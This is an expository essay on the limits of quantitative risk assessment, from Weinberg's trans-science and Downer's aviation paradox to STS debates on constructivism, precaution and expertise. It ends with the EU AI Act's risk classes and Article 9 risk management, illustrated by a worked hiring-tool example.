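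Weinberg's best-known example concerns mice and radiation. Thirty roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that standard-setters then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by 0.15 / 30 = 0.5%. Detecting so small an increase would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60% confidence. The numbers are so large because mutations also vary by chance, so detecting an effect one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many animals.

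A severe reactor accident raises the same difficulty. Weinberg suggested that someone might measure its probability directly by building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

Weinberg extended the term to two other situations. Social scientists cannot reliably predict what a particular person will do, because people vary and make conscious choices. Scientists also cannot settle by experiment which research is most worth funding, because that depends on values. These problems differ, since more money could in principle buy more mice for an experiment, but the choice of which research to fund would still depend on values.

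Weinberg wanted scientists to answer whatever they could and to leave the remaining factual disputes to formal hearings, where each side could cross-examine the other. Politicians would decide questions of value. This proposal is sensible but incomplete, because someone first has to decide which questions are trans-scientific, and the EPA's disputes over cancer policy show how much can depend on that decision. Whether a question is trans-scientific can also change. Weinberg noted that indirect but inconclusive experiments already suggested that the effect of low-dose X-rays was not proportional to dose.

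### Why airliners are reliable anyway

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) tries to explain how aviation regulators can predict a failure rate of one in a billion hours, which should be impossible if nobody can test for it. Modern airliners have flown long enough to show that their critical systems are about as reliable as regulators said they would be.

Downer argues that official tests and calculations cannot fully explain why airliners are so reliable. To find out whether an engine can survive a collision with birds, for instance, testers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, since thawed ones lose moisture. Engineers still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast they should be going. A second engine does not fully solve the problem, because birds fly in flocks and may hit both engines. These doubts matter far more when the target is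 one failure in a billion hours than they would for a machine that could fail once a year.

Downer argues that regulators succeed because new airliners closely resemble old ones. Manufacturers keep the same basic design for decades and wait for air forces to try out new technology, such as electronic flight controls and composite materials. Regulators can then rely on the record of earlier aircraft, much as an insurer relies on past claims. The industry also investigates its failures thoroughly. After two de Havilland Comets were lost in the 1950s, investigators traced the cause to stress at the corners of the rectangular windows, which earlier pressure tests had not revealed. Airliner windows have been rounded ever since.

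Concorde is Downer's counterexample. It had an unusual wing, flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed special alloys to withstand the heat. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. Concorde had a perfect record until one crashed near Paris in 2000. But by the 3 / T rule, even 50,000 flights without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights. That bound is much too weak to show that Concorde was as safe as an ordinary airliner.

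Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety. One crash is weak evidence for this, because it is compatible with a crash rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 and one in 2 million flights. The record supports the narrower conclusion that regulators lacked good grounds for their confidence.

The same argument applies more strongly to reactors, which are few in number and vary in design. Confirming a rate of one large release in a million reactor-years would take three million reactor-years without one. The world's roughly 400 reactors would need 7,500 years to accumulate that many, even if they were all identical. Reactor operators learn from small failures and near misses, as the industry did after Three Mile Island, so they don't rely on calculation alone, but they cannot check the calculated rate of large releases against experience as airlines can with their crash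 rates.

The failure rate of earlier aircraft is a good guide to the next one only if the company is still as careful as it was, which is an example of Wynne's indeterminacy. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon, apparently because workers had not installed its bolts. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer sees this as a sign that Boeing's culture had deteriorated, though he cautions against drawing large conclusions from one case.

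### Harms that nobody listed

Tests and records can help only with failures that someone is looking for. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in refrigerators in the 1930s as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable gases. They do not burn and barely react with anything, so assessors had little reason to worry about them. But this stability also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Early assessments left out ozone loss entirely, rather than giving it too low a probability.

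The European Environment Agency included CFCs and BSE in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of cases in which governments acted too late. Asking what a competent assessor could have known at each date helps distinguish harms that were unknowable from harms that were ignored.

In the 1930s, probably nobody could have predicted the damage to the ozone layer. By 1972, Weinberg was discussing whether exhaust from supersonic aircraft might harm it, so scientists had begun to consider that industry could damage it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. From then on, ozone loss was a case of uncertainty rather than ignorance, because the possibility was known but its probability was disputed.

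Governments partly acted on the warning. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* recounts that the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had agreed by 1978 to ban aerosol sprays containing CFCs. Progress then slowed because of industry lobbying and a new US government hostile to environmental regulation. Scientists' predictions of ozone loss also kept changing, which helped those who wanted to wait. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out almost 99% of ozone-depleting substances.

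Society was ignorant of the danger from CFCs until the early 1970s, though Faber and colleagues describe that ignorance as lasting until the ozone hole appeared in 1985. Governments had eleven years' warning before then and only partly heeded it. The hole's size and location still came as a surprise, because the models had predicted gradual thinning and had left out reactions on ice clouds over the poles.

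BSE fits the idea of an unlisted harm less well, because a British government working party had listed the outcome and misjudged its likelihood. In 1989 the working party thought it most unlikely that the disease would affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. In 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in people. Stirling counts BSE among the cases where officials were slow to acknowledge possibilities that dissenting scientists had raised.

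Faber and colleagues distinguish "closed" ignorance, in which people do not realise or refuse to admit that they are ignorant, from "open" ignorance, in which they know that they may have missed something. At a British public meeting in 2001, a government commission asked the chair of the committee that advised on releasing GM organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which unknowns it meant. When pressed to warn ministers that there might be some, the chair refused, saying that scientists could not proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow". Wynne quotes the exchange as proof that some senior scientists do not understand the problem.

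The chair had a point, because nobody can test for a harm that nobody can name, and a warning about unknown unknowns would apply equally to every new product. Assessors could give a more useful warning by identifying where surprises are more likely or would do more damage. Wynne suggests that they are more likely when companies rush immature science to market. They would do more damage when a product persists in the environment. Before anyone suspected that CFCs harmed the ozone layer, an assessor could have warned that they last for decades and spread around the world, so any harm they turned out to cause would be widespread and slow to reverse.

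### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians share Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability and see no need for a separate category of uncertainty. Their argument, which also supports numerical estimates of AI catastrophe, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can express any degree of belief as a probability.
2. An assessor who refuses to state a probability still has beliefs, and hides them from criticism.
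3. Any decision implies a probability anyway.
4. Assessors should therefore state their probabilities openly, so that other people can challenge them.

The usual support for the first premise comes from betting. Someone who would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth €1 if a dam fails is treating the probability of failure as 0.2. Knight made a similar concession when he wrote that, in a single isolated case, people turn their opinion into something like a probability and act on it as they would on a measured one. But the premise requires an outcome that someone can describe. Nobody in 1950 could have bet on CFCs destroying ozone. A Bayesian could have given a probability to "some harm not on the list", as Kaplan and Garrick did with their extra row, but could not have said what the harm was or how to prevent it.

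The second premise is often right. Littlewood and Strigini describe software engineers who reject probabilities for design faults but still recommend certain methods. The engineers presumably believe that these methods make accidents less frequent, and that belief would be hard to defend without talking about likelihood. But sometimes "I don't know" accurately describes what an assessor knows, and a made-up number would be less accurate.

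An example supports the third premise. Suppose a government refuses to spend €10 million a year on a safeguard that would certainly prevent an accident costing €10 billion. If it wants the lowest expected cost, it must think the accident has a probability below one in 1,000 per year. We cannot tell from the decision whether it believes the probability is one in 2,000 or one in 2 million. Governments might also follow a rule that does not require a probability, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case. So a decision may imply a limit on the probability, but only if the decision-maker is minimising expected cost.

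Even if all three premises were true, the resulting number might tell other people very little. Probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability, for instance by adding up to 1. A person can satisfy these rules with almost no evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show this with a Bayesian formula for a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. In its simplest form, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

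(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

where b represents the engineer's confidence before the test. The chance is 50% when t = b + t₀. Imagine two engineers who watch the same program run for 1,000 hours without a failure.

| | b, in hours | Even chance of running for another |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with no prior confidence | 0 | 1,000 hours |
| Engineer with strong prior confidence | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 hours |

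Both engineers reasoned correctly from the same test, but their answers differ by a factor of about 1,000. The second engineer's answer comes almost entirely from the belief he or she started with. Such a belief may have a good basis, such as the record of very similar programs, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that it needs one. A reader who sees only the figure of 1,001,000 hours cannot tell whether the engineer's belief has a good basis.

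### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Some risk analysts accept probabilities but think they should not be reported alone. Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger recommends reporting each probability with a rating of the strength of the knowledge behind it. The rating would depend on whether the assumptions are reasonable, how much reliable data analysts have, whether experts agree, and how well anyone understands the process. For example, a person might have the same probability of dying in a road accident as in a reactor accident, with strong knowledge behind the first estimate and weak knowledge behind the second.

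Littlewood and Strigini take a similar approach but express the doubt as a probability too. They want engineers to pair each claim about a system with their confidence in it. Suppose an emergency shutdown system works 4,600 times in a row in realistic tests. Standard statistics give these results:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 1,000 uses | 99% |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 uses | 37% |
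| Fails less than once in 100,000 uses | 4% |

An engineer who reported only "less than once in 100,000" might be right, but the test would barely support the claim. Reporting the confidence with the figure makes this obvious. They see it as an advantage of probability that an analysis can show how little anyone knows about a system before it enters service.

The confidence figures still depend on assumptions, such as whether the tests resemble real emergencies. Littlewood and Strigini would include this doubt in the confidence, which requires another estimate. Aven's rating avoids the extra number, but "weak knowledge" is hard to use in a calculation, and two analysts may disagree about what counts as weak. Confidence figures are better suited to a system that engineers can test thousands of times. For a reactor accident or a new technology, a plain statement of what the probability is based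 on may be more informative than a second probability with the same weaknesses.

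## Does the critique lead to relativism or paralysis?

STS scholars have shown that assessors can calculate correctly and still disagree, because they drew different boundaries, counted different harms or put numbers on things nobody knew. Some critics reply that this leaves no way to call one assessment better than another, or to decide anything. Whether these critics are right depends on how much the STS scholars claim.

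The most modest claim is that assessments contain judgements. Almost everyone accepts this, including the National Research Council in its Red Book and the specialists who reviewed the Rasmussen study.

Wynne, Jasanoff and Stirling all hold the stronger view that facts alone never determine which framing is right. For example, tests on the valves at a waterworks cannot show whether an assessment should include tanker crashes. Wrigley (2025) explains in *Bring in the Sceptics*, an introduction to STS for lawyers, that what is important enough to investigate is already a social or political question.

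The strongest claim is that risk is only a social construction, so no account of a danger is more correct than another. The geographer John Adams comes close to this in *Risk and Culture* (2016), a chapter named after a 1982 book by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Adams writes that "all risk is perceived", because risk concerns the future, which exists only in the imagination. But people can imagine the future wrongly, and the man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in his mailbox could still have been bitten by the rattlesnake inside it.

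Strong constructivism is the view that risk is only a social construction. Weak constructivism is the view that people construct assessments by choosing what to count and how, but that the world limits which ones can be right. Wynne stressed in 1984 that nobody can define a risk problem objectively, which may sound like strong constructivism. But Wynne also wrote that the aim was "not to suggest that formal risk assessment should not be pursued", and called science's reliance on informal judgement a tribute to its flexibility.

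### Douglas and Wildavsky's *Risk and Culture*

Douglas and Wildavsky started from the fact that nobody can calculate the total risk they face. People therefore have to choose which dangers to worry about and ignore the rest. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who reviewed their book for The New York Review of Books in 1982, retold its example of a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but worried mainly about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning.

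Douglas and Wildavsky thought Americans selected dangers in a similar way. Members of environmental groups can leave at any time because membership is voluntary, and a shared belief in an outside evil, such as pollution, helps keep them together. On this account, an egalitarian group such as Friends of the Earth needs a threat like pollution, while an older and more hierarchical one such as the Sierra Club worries more about changes to its own structure.

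This is a theory about what people pay attention to, and it could be true even if pollution is as dangerous as the campaigners believe. Hacking found it inviting but thought the evidence was largely anecdotal. He also objected that Douglas and Wildavsky played down the facts. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believe that drinking milk too soon after eating vegetables harms the cows. That belief is false, but most industrial pollutants do make people ill or uncomfortable. Douglas had taught for years in London, near a gas plant that, according to a British government report, had a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that would kill more than 1,500 people. Hacking doubted that anyone needed sociology to explain why people fear such dangers.

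Douglas and Wildavsky also made the strongest claim in places. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, quotes them as writing that "any form of life can be justified" and that nobody can call one better or worse than another. Within two pages they denied being relativists, saying that they were only describing the consequences of different ways of organising society. They also admitted a "bias toward the center", meaning established institutions such as government and large companies.

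Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher, points out that these positions conflict. If no attitude to risk is better than another, environmentalists cannot be more mistaken than the companies they criticise. She adds that explaining where a belief comes from does not show that it is false. Campaigners cited an estimate that asbestos would kill 400,000 American workers. That estimate was a good reason to fear asbestos, whether or not the campaigners' groups also needed an enemy.

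The theory of attention does not depend on the claim that every attitude is equally justified. Researchers could test the theory by comparing groups that face the same hazard but are organized differently, to see whether they fear different things.

### Can one assessment still be worse than another?

If every assessment has a framing, so does every criticism of one. Wynne called it arbitrary to assume that coal plants would back up solar power, but assuming clean back-up is also a choice.

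Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, accuses several STS scholars of contradicting themselves in the same way as the Greek philosopher Protagoras. If Protagoras says that every opinion is true for the person who holds it, he has to grant the truth of Socrates's opinion that he is wrong. This is a good objection to strong constructivism, because if no account of risk is better than another, a risk analyst has no reason to prefer the constructivist's. But the objection doesn't refute the claim about framing, because an assessment can have a framing and still be correct. Wynne, for example, can admit to having chosen a boundary and then argue for it.

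Assessors can also be wrong within a framing. In the invented comparison of fuel and solar power for a city, anyone who accepts the same boundary and accident rates has to accept the same totals, even if they hoped for a different result.

A framing can also be wrong for its purpose. Someone who counts only deaths at the power plants leaves out more than half of the deaths on each side, so a government cannot use the count to learn how many workers die to supply the city, though it may be all a plant manager needs. People can disagree about the purpose, but once they agree on one, they can reject many framings.

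Shrader-Frechette takes a middle position between cultural relativists and people she calls naive positivists, including the engineers Chauncey Starr and Christopher Whipple. She says they treat risk estimation as value-free and want to judge all hazards by a common rule, such as ignoring any below a certain probability. Against the relativists, she writes that "constructs don't kill people" but faulty reactors do. She also recalls that shoe shops in the 1950s X-rayed customers' feet to check the fit, and that the practice ended as people learned how harmful radiation is.

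Her own position, which she calls scientific proceduralism, is that an evaluation of risk is objective to the extent that it:

- withstands criticism from scientists and from the people exposed to the hazard;
- changes when new facts about probabilities emerge;
- helps to explain and predict both the hazard and people's responses to it.

These tests can separate the good and bad parts of a single study. The accident at Three Mile Island supported the Rasmussen study's warning about small leaks and human error, but its overall risk estimate did not withstand review. The tests are less helpful for very rare accidents, because nobody can wait long enough to check the predictions. They also don't settle what to do when scientists and residents keep disagreeing. In such cases, Shrader-Frechette recommends negotiation, informed consent and compensation, which may produce a fair decision without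 showing who was right about the danger.

The same standards apply to the public's arguments. Shrader-Frechette reports that opponents of nuclear power pointed to a US law limiting how much reactor operators would have to pay after an accident. They argued that severe accidents must be likely if the industry needed this protection. That does not follow, because a company would also want protection from a very unlikely accident if the damages could bankrupt it.

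### Does precaution forbid everything?

Many critics of conventional risk assessment favour the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it requires governments to restrict any activity that might cause serious harm, even if the harm is unproven. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country deciding what to do with its nuclear reactors, for example, would face this problem.

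| Option | Serious harm it might cause |
|---|---|
| Keep the reactors running | A large release of radioactivity |
| Close them and burn coal | Deaths from air pollution and climate change |
| Close them and use less electricity | Deaths during heatwaves and power cuts |

The strong principle rules out all three. In Sunstein's view, people think it gives them guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone who thinks mainly of Chernobyl will see closing the reactors as the cautious choice and may forget about the dangers of coal.

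Sunstein is right about the strong precautionary principle, but there are weaker versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. This rules out one excuse for inaction and leaves governments free to choose among the options. Sunstein does not object to this kind of precaution.

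Stirling treats precaution mainly as a way to carry out an assessment. He argues that when the basis for probabilities is weak, assessors should look at more options and more kinds of harm before anyone decides. The government would then see all three rows of the table, as Sunstein also wants, but Sunstein relies much more than Stirling on cost-benefit analysis for the next step. Jasanoff complains that American critics dismissed Europe's use of precaution as a political escape from rigorous science, without considering that it might be a reasonable response to uncertainty.

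Some precautionary rules always allow at least one option. One is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Shrader-Frechette prefers it for many decisions under uncertainty. If the worst outcomes of three options are 50,000, 30,000 and 10,000 deaths, the government picks the third. Maximin's weakness is that it ignores likelihood. A government that followed it strictly would accept 9,999 certain deaths to avoid any possibility of 10,000. The rule therefore makes sense only where nobody has a sound basis for probabilities. Where that basis is missing, Sunstein accepts a similar rule for potential catastrophes.

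In practice, opponents can block a project without any such rule. Shrader-Frechette reports that public opposition defeated about half of the attempts to find sites for US oil refineries in the 1980s. These failures cost the companies money, but refusing to build is also a decision, and it may be a good one. Even the companies behind the Californian gas terminals eventually said that the state did not need the terminals.

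### Doubt as a strategy

Companies have also delayed decisions by asking for more evidence. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Five years later an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The epidemiologist David Michaels adapted the phrase for the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), his history of how industries have used scientific uncertainty to resist regulation. Tobacco companies could keep selling cigarettes without proving they were safe, as long as enough people thought that scientists still disagreed.

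This tactic troubled the French sociologist Bruno Latour, one of the best-known figures in STS. In 2003 the *New York Times* quoted Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, who acknowledged that the scientific debate on global warming was "closing against us" but told politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour (2004), in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, admitted to having spent years on much the same issue, showing how uncertain scientific facts are while scientists are still establishing them. Latour had wanted to free the public from claims that experts had declared settled too early, but the greater danger now seemed to be public distrust of well-established facts.

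Latour did not give up constructivism. "The question was never to get away from facts but closer to them," he wrote, and he wanted critics to add to people's understanding of a fact instead of only taking it apart. The aim is appealing, but a regulator can't use it to distinguish an honest doubt from a strategic one.

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2017) think STS shares some of the responsibility. Scholars in the field follow a principle of symmetry, explaining true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Collins and Evans argue that the logic of this principle "invites exactly the scepticism about experts" now common in politics. Others in the field reject this, and Michael Lynch has called it "the height of hubris" to think that STS gave rise to the techniques for manufacturing controversies. The tobacco memo supports Lynch on where the techniques came from, since it is older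 than most of the field. STS could still have made such doubts more respectable, though that would be hard to measure.

Weak constructivists can also answer the tobacco companies, which argued that regulators should wait because the evidence was incomplete. Evidence is always incomplete, and because of inductive risk, how much is enough depends partly on the harm from each kind of mistake. Waiting for more proof about cigarettes meant accepting more deaths if the scientists were right. Strong constructivists cannot give this answer, because they cannot say that the evidence against smoking was better than the evidence for its safety.

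People can still misuse the weaker critique. In its 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA made a common STS complaint about false certainty against estimates of the health benefits but not against estimates of the costs to industry. Anyone judging such an argument can check whether the critic holds the evidence on both sides to the same standard.

### Where should participation stop?

If people without scientific training sometimes know things that experts have missed, it is unclear who should be left out of a technical decision. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, call this the problem of extension. They accept that STS has shown why certified experts should not decide alone. But they think the field has failed to set a limit on participation, and that referring every technical question to the widest democratic process risks "technological paralysis". Politicians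 often have to act before scientists agree, and before it is clear who the real experts were.

Their answer is to rely on experts, whether or not they have degrees. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert. In their view, long experience had made the Cumbrian farmers experts on hill sheep, so scientists had good reason to consult them, but this gave no special standing to people in London who had never kept sheep.

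Evans and Plows, in *Discriminating Citizens*, build on this by separating the technical and political parts of a decision. Anyone with relevant specialist knowledge should contribute to the technical part, and all citizens have a claim to take part in the political one. At a waterworks, for example, engineers and tanker drivers would estimate how often someone overfills the chlorine tank, and the whole town would decide whether the neighbours should have to live with the risk.

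Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, replies that Collins and Evans have misunderstood the dispute. Wynne accepts that scientists know more than other people about technical questions in their own field, but says the dispute is about who decides which questions matter. Officials who call a new technology a "risk issue" assume that people care only about its risks, so anyone who rejects the experts' answer appears ignorant. Wynne also doubts that politics can be kept separate from the technical work, because experts make choices about the question during that work and officials then present the result as pure science.

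Jasanoff's answer is to make expert advice accountable to the public. Governments rarely ask advisers only for facts from their own discipline. They want a balanced opinion, based on incomplete knowledge, about a problem that crosses several fields. Jasanoff calls this "hybrid judgment" because it combines technical and moral considerations. The public therefore needs some control over the institutions through which experts give advice, in addition to checks that the science is good and the experts are unbiased. Jasanoff (2022) adds in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* that experts have to earn credibility in some of the same ways as politicians, for instance by respecting different points of view.

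A case from Flint, Michigan, supports part of each side's argument. *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025) discusses the work of Marc Edwards, a specialist on lead in water. Edwards concluded that the city's new water supply was drawing lead out of the pipes, and the city switched back to its old one. Shobita Parthasarathy, a critic of Collins and his colleagues, argues that Edwards's focus on lead made him overlook other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease. They answer that a better investigator would have followed up all the residents' complaints. It took a specialist to explain the lead, as Collins and Evans would expect, but choosing what to investigate was part of the technical work, which supports Wynne's point.

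The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is a harder case for Wynne and Jasanoff. In the 1990s some British parents noticed signs of autism in their children soon after vaccination and blamed the vaccine. Epidemiologists found no detectable increase in autism in countries that had adopted the vaccine. Collins and colleagues, relying partly on their own memories and notes of meetings, write that Jasanoff, Wynne and others in STS sided with the parents. According to Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop, Wynne said the parents were asking "relevant questions" and that others had dismissed them unreasonably.

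It was reasonable for the parents to ask whether the vaccine had caused their children's autism, but it had not. Suppose 600,000 children receive the vaccine in a year, 1% of them are autistic, and their parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the 12 months after vaccination. About 115 families (6,000 / 52) would notice signs within a week of the vaccination by coincidence. The parents had seen the change in their own children, but only a comparison of many children could show whether the vaccine had caused it. The Cumbrian farmers, by contrast, had learned how sheep behaved from years of working with them.

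### The version that survives

The four objections limit the claim that facts alone do not determine a single framing, but they do not refute it. Critics have to accept that facts can prove an assessment wrong and that a framing can be unsuitable for its purpose. They have to examine the dangers of inaction as closely as those of action, and the evidence for safety as closely as the evidence for harm. They can ask for a wider public to help choose the questions without treating everyone as equally qualified to answer them.

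Wynne sometimes claims more than this. He described the two sides' definitions of the system at the Windscale inquiry as equally defensible, but a critic has to show this case by case. Saying that an assessor made choices is not enough, because even the best assessments involve choices. A critic of the gas terminal studies could make a stronger case by pointing out that most of the assessors never considered whether an earthquake might break several tanks at once, and then showing that including this possibility could change the decision.

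## Legal risk categories and fundamental rights: the EU AI Act and NIST's framework

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires risk assessments for many AI systems. Most of the assessments described so far estimated deaths, injuries or illness, but under the Act companies must also assess risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

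The Act sorts AI systems into classes and attaches heavier duties to those that legislators considered more dangerous. An HR department might come across software from every class.

| Class | Legal consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sale and use banned, with few exceptions | Software that infers employees' emotions from their faces |
| High-risk | The provider must manage risks, test, keep records and allow for human oversight | Software that ranks job applicants |
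| Transparency duties | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions |
| Everything else | No new duties | A spam filter |

General-purpose models have separate rules, which their developers can meet by following the Code of Practice.

In *The European Union's AI Act*, the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung explain that a system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. The list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

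The provider of a listed system can declare that the system poses no significant risk, but must justify the claim and register the system. This exemption might cover a program that only converts applications into a standard format, but it excludes systems that profile people, such as a tool that ranks applicants.

The boundaries between classes are sharp. Emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and schools but legal in most other places. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Kaminski warned in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that such tiers could cause "cliff effects". The provider of a system just inside the high-risk class has a long list of duties, while the provider of a similar system just outside it has almost none.

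### A hiring tool under Article 9

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for office jobs. Article 9 of the Act requires it to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. In outline, the company must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate those risks, including the risks from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer who rejects everyone below a certain score without reading their applications;
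3. reduce the risks through design, then through further controls, instructions and training;
4. test the tool against measures and thresholds chosen in advance;
5. judge whether the remaining, or "residual", risk is acceptable;
6. watch for new risks after the sale and repeat the process.

The Act defines risk in the conventional way, but the company assessing the risk of discrimination first has to decide what to measure. In this hypothetical test, the tool treats qualified men and women alike, and unqualified men and women alike.

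| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 | 70 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 45% | 31% |

The tool passes if fairness means that qualified people have the same chance whatever their sex, but fails if it means that men and women are selected at the same rate. To equalise the rates without rejecting more men, it would have to select 140 more women, of whom at most 60 would be qualified. Someone could also object to the company's definition of "qualified", especially if the company copied it from an employer's past decisions. Kaminski points out that lawyers have long disagreed about whether equality means treating everyone the same or correcting for existing disadvantage. Testing for "fairness"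 involves the same disagreement, even though it looks like an engineering task.

The company also decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. It then signs a declaration that the tool complies with the Act, attaches the CE mark that EU law requires on many products, and enters the tool in a public register. Except for certain biometric systems, nobody outside the company has to check its assessment before the sale. Smuha and Yeung question whether providers should decide what risk is acceptable, since the applicants who bear the risk might judge it very differently.

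They support their doubts by comparing toy safety in the EU and the US. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the US, which requires independent checks. Some of this difference could be because European authorities look harder for dangerous toys. Independent certification can fail too. A German certifier approved the French company PIP's breast implants after auditing the company's quality management system. It did not have to inspect the implants, which contained industrial silicone.

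The employer must also follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep logs. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must usually also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. A city council would therefore have to assess the hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer would not. The lawyer Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, compares this with EU data protection law, under which an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the regulator before going ahead. The council has no such obligation under the AI Act and files only a summary of its assessment.

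### When to stop reducing risk

The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this requirement does very little to define how much reduction is enough, because a provider can always add another safeguard.

The phrase came from EU rules on medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. The organisations that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop adding safety measures. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Companies still considered costs under the stricter rule, but they now had a reason to hide it.

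The hiring tool wrongly rejects 160 of the 800 qualified applicants. Suppose each extra round of human review costs €50,000 and halves the number of wrongful rejections.

| Round of review | Wrongful rejections left | Cost per rejection prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | €625 |
| 2 | 40 | €1,250 |
| 3 | 20 | €2,500 |
| 4 | 10 | €5,000 |
| 5 | 5 | €10,000 |

"As far as possible" gives the company no reason to stop after any of these rounds. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. It takes account of how likely and severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and whether it makes the product less useful. If a wrongful rejection counts as a loss of €2,000, the company would stop the reviews after round two under a simple cost-benefit comparison.

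Fraser and Bello y Villarino also suggest a more cautious rule from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the company would have to continue through round four. Both rules determine when the company may stop, but only after somebody has decided that avoiding a wrongful rejection is worth €2,000. They accept that such judgements are political and want regulators and affected groups to help make them.

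The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's wording, "as far as technically feasible". It left out the Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable and the Parliament's mention of outside experts and stakeholders. The new wording does not by itself solve the problem, because round five is technically feasible.

Companies are likely to look to technical standards. European standards bodies are writing them at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows an approved standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Smuha and Yeung object that large companies tend to dominate standards committees, whose members are mostly engineers with little knowledge of human rights law. Companies may also follow current industry ideas of good practice, which can change for commercial reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recall that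 in January 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, under competitive pressure from OpenAI. A rule based on current practice becomes less strict if leading companies relax their safeguards together.

### Can a right be at risk?

Yeung, who wrote most of the chapter's discussion of enforcement, has a more basic doubt about whether engineers can ever turn fundamental rights into general standards with precise measurements. People can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals and machinery, but fundamental rights are "political constructs", and whether someone has interfered with one depends on the right and the circumstances. Yet the rules of one European standards body call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods".

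If the hiring tool rejects applicants without a driving licence, it excludes many people with disabilities. The employer can probably justify this for a delivery driver's job, but probably not for a job in accounts. The software and the rejection rate could be identical in both cases, yet only one would be unlawful discrimination. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* likewise concludes that standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and a court has to decide them.

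Measurement is still useful here. Courts consider statistics in discrimination cases, and a gap between 45% and 31% gives an investigator a good reason to look further. A standard could require providers to measure and publish such gaps, but it could not establish that a gap below, say, five percentage points violates nobody's rights.

The sociologist Isabel Kusche argued in 2024 that treating rights as things at risk leads the Act into three paradoxes. One concerns legal certainty. Legislators treat fundamental rights as a fixed standard for judging AI, but they passed the Act because they feared AI would undermine those rights. Another concerns trust. People are supposed to trust AI systems that respect their rights, but they need reassurance only because the systems might not respect them. Neither is much of a contradiction. Governments also write building codes because buildings can collapse,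 and people can reasonably put more trust in a building that meets the code.

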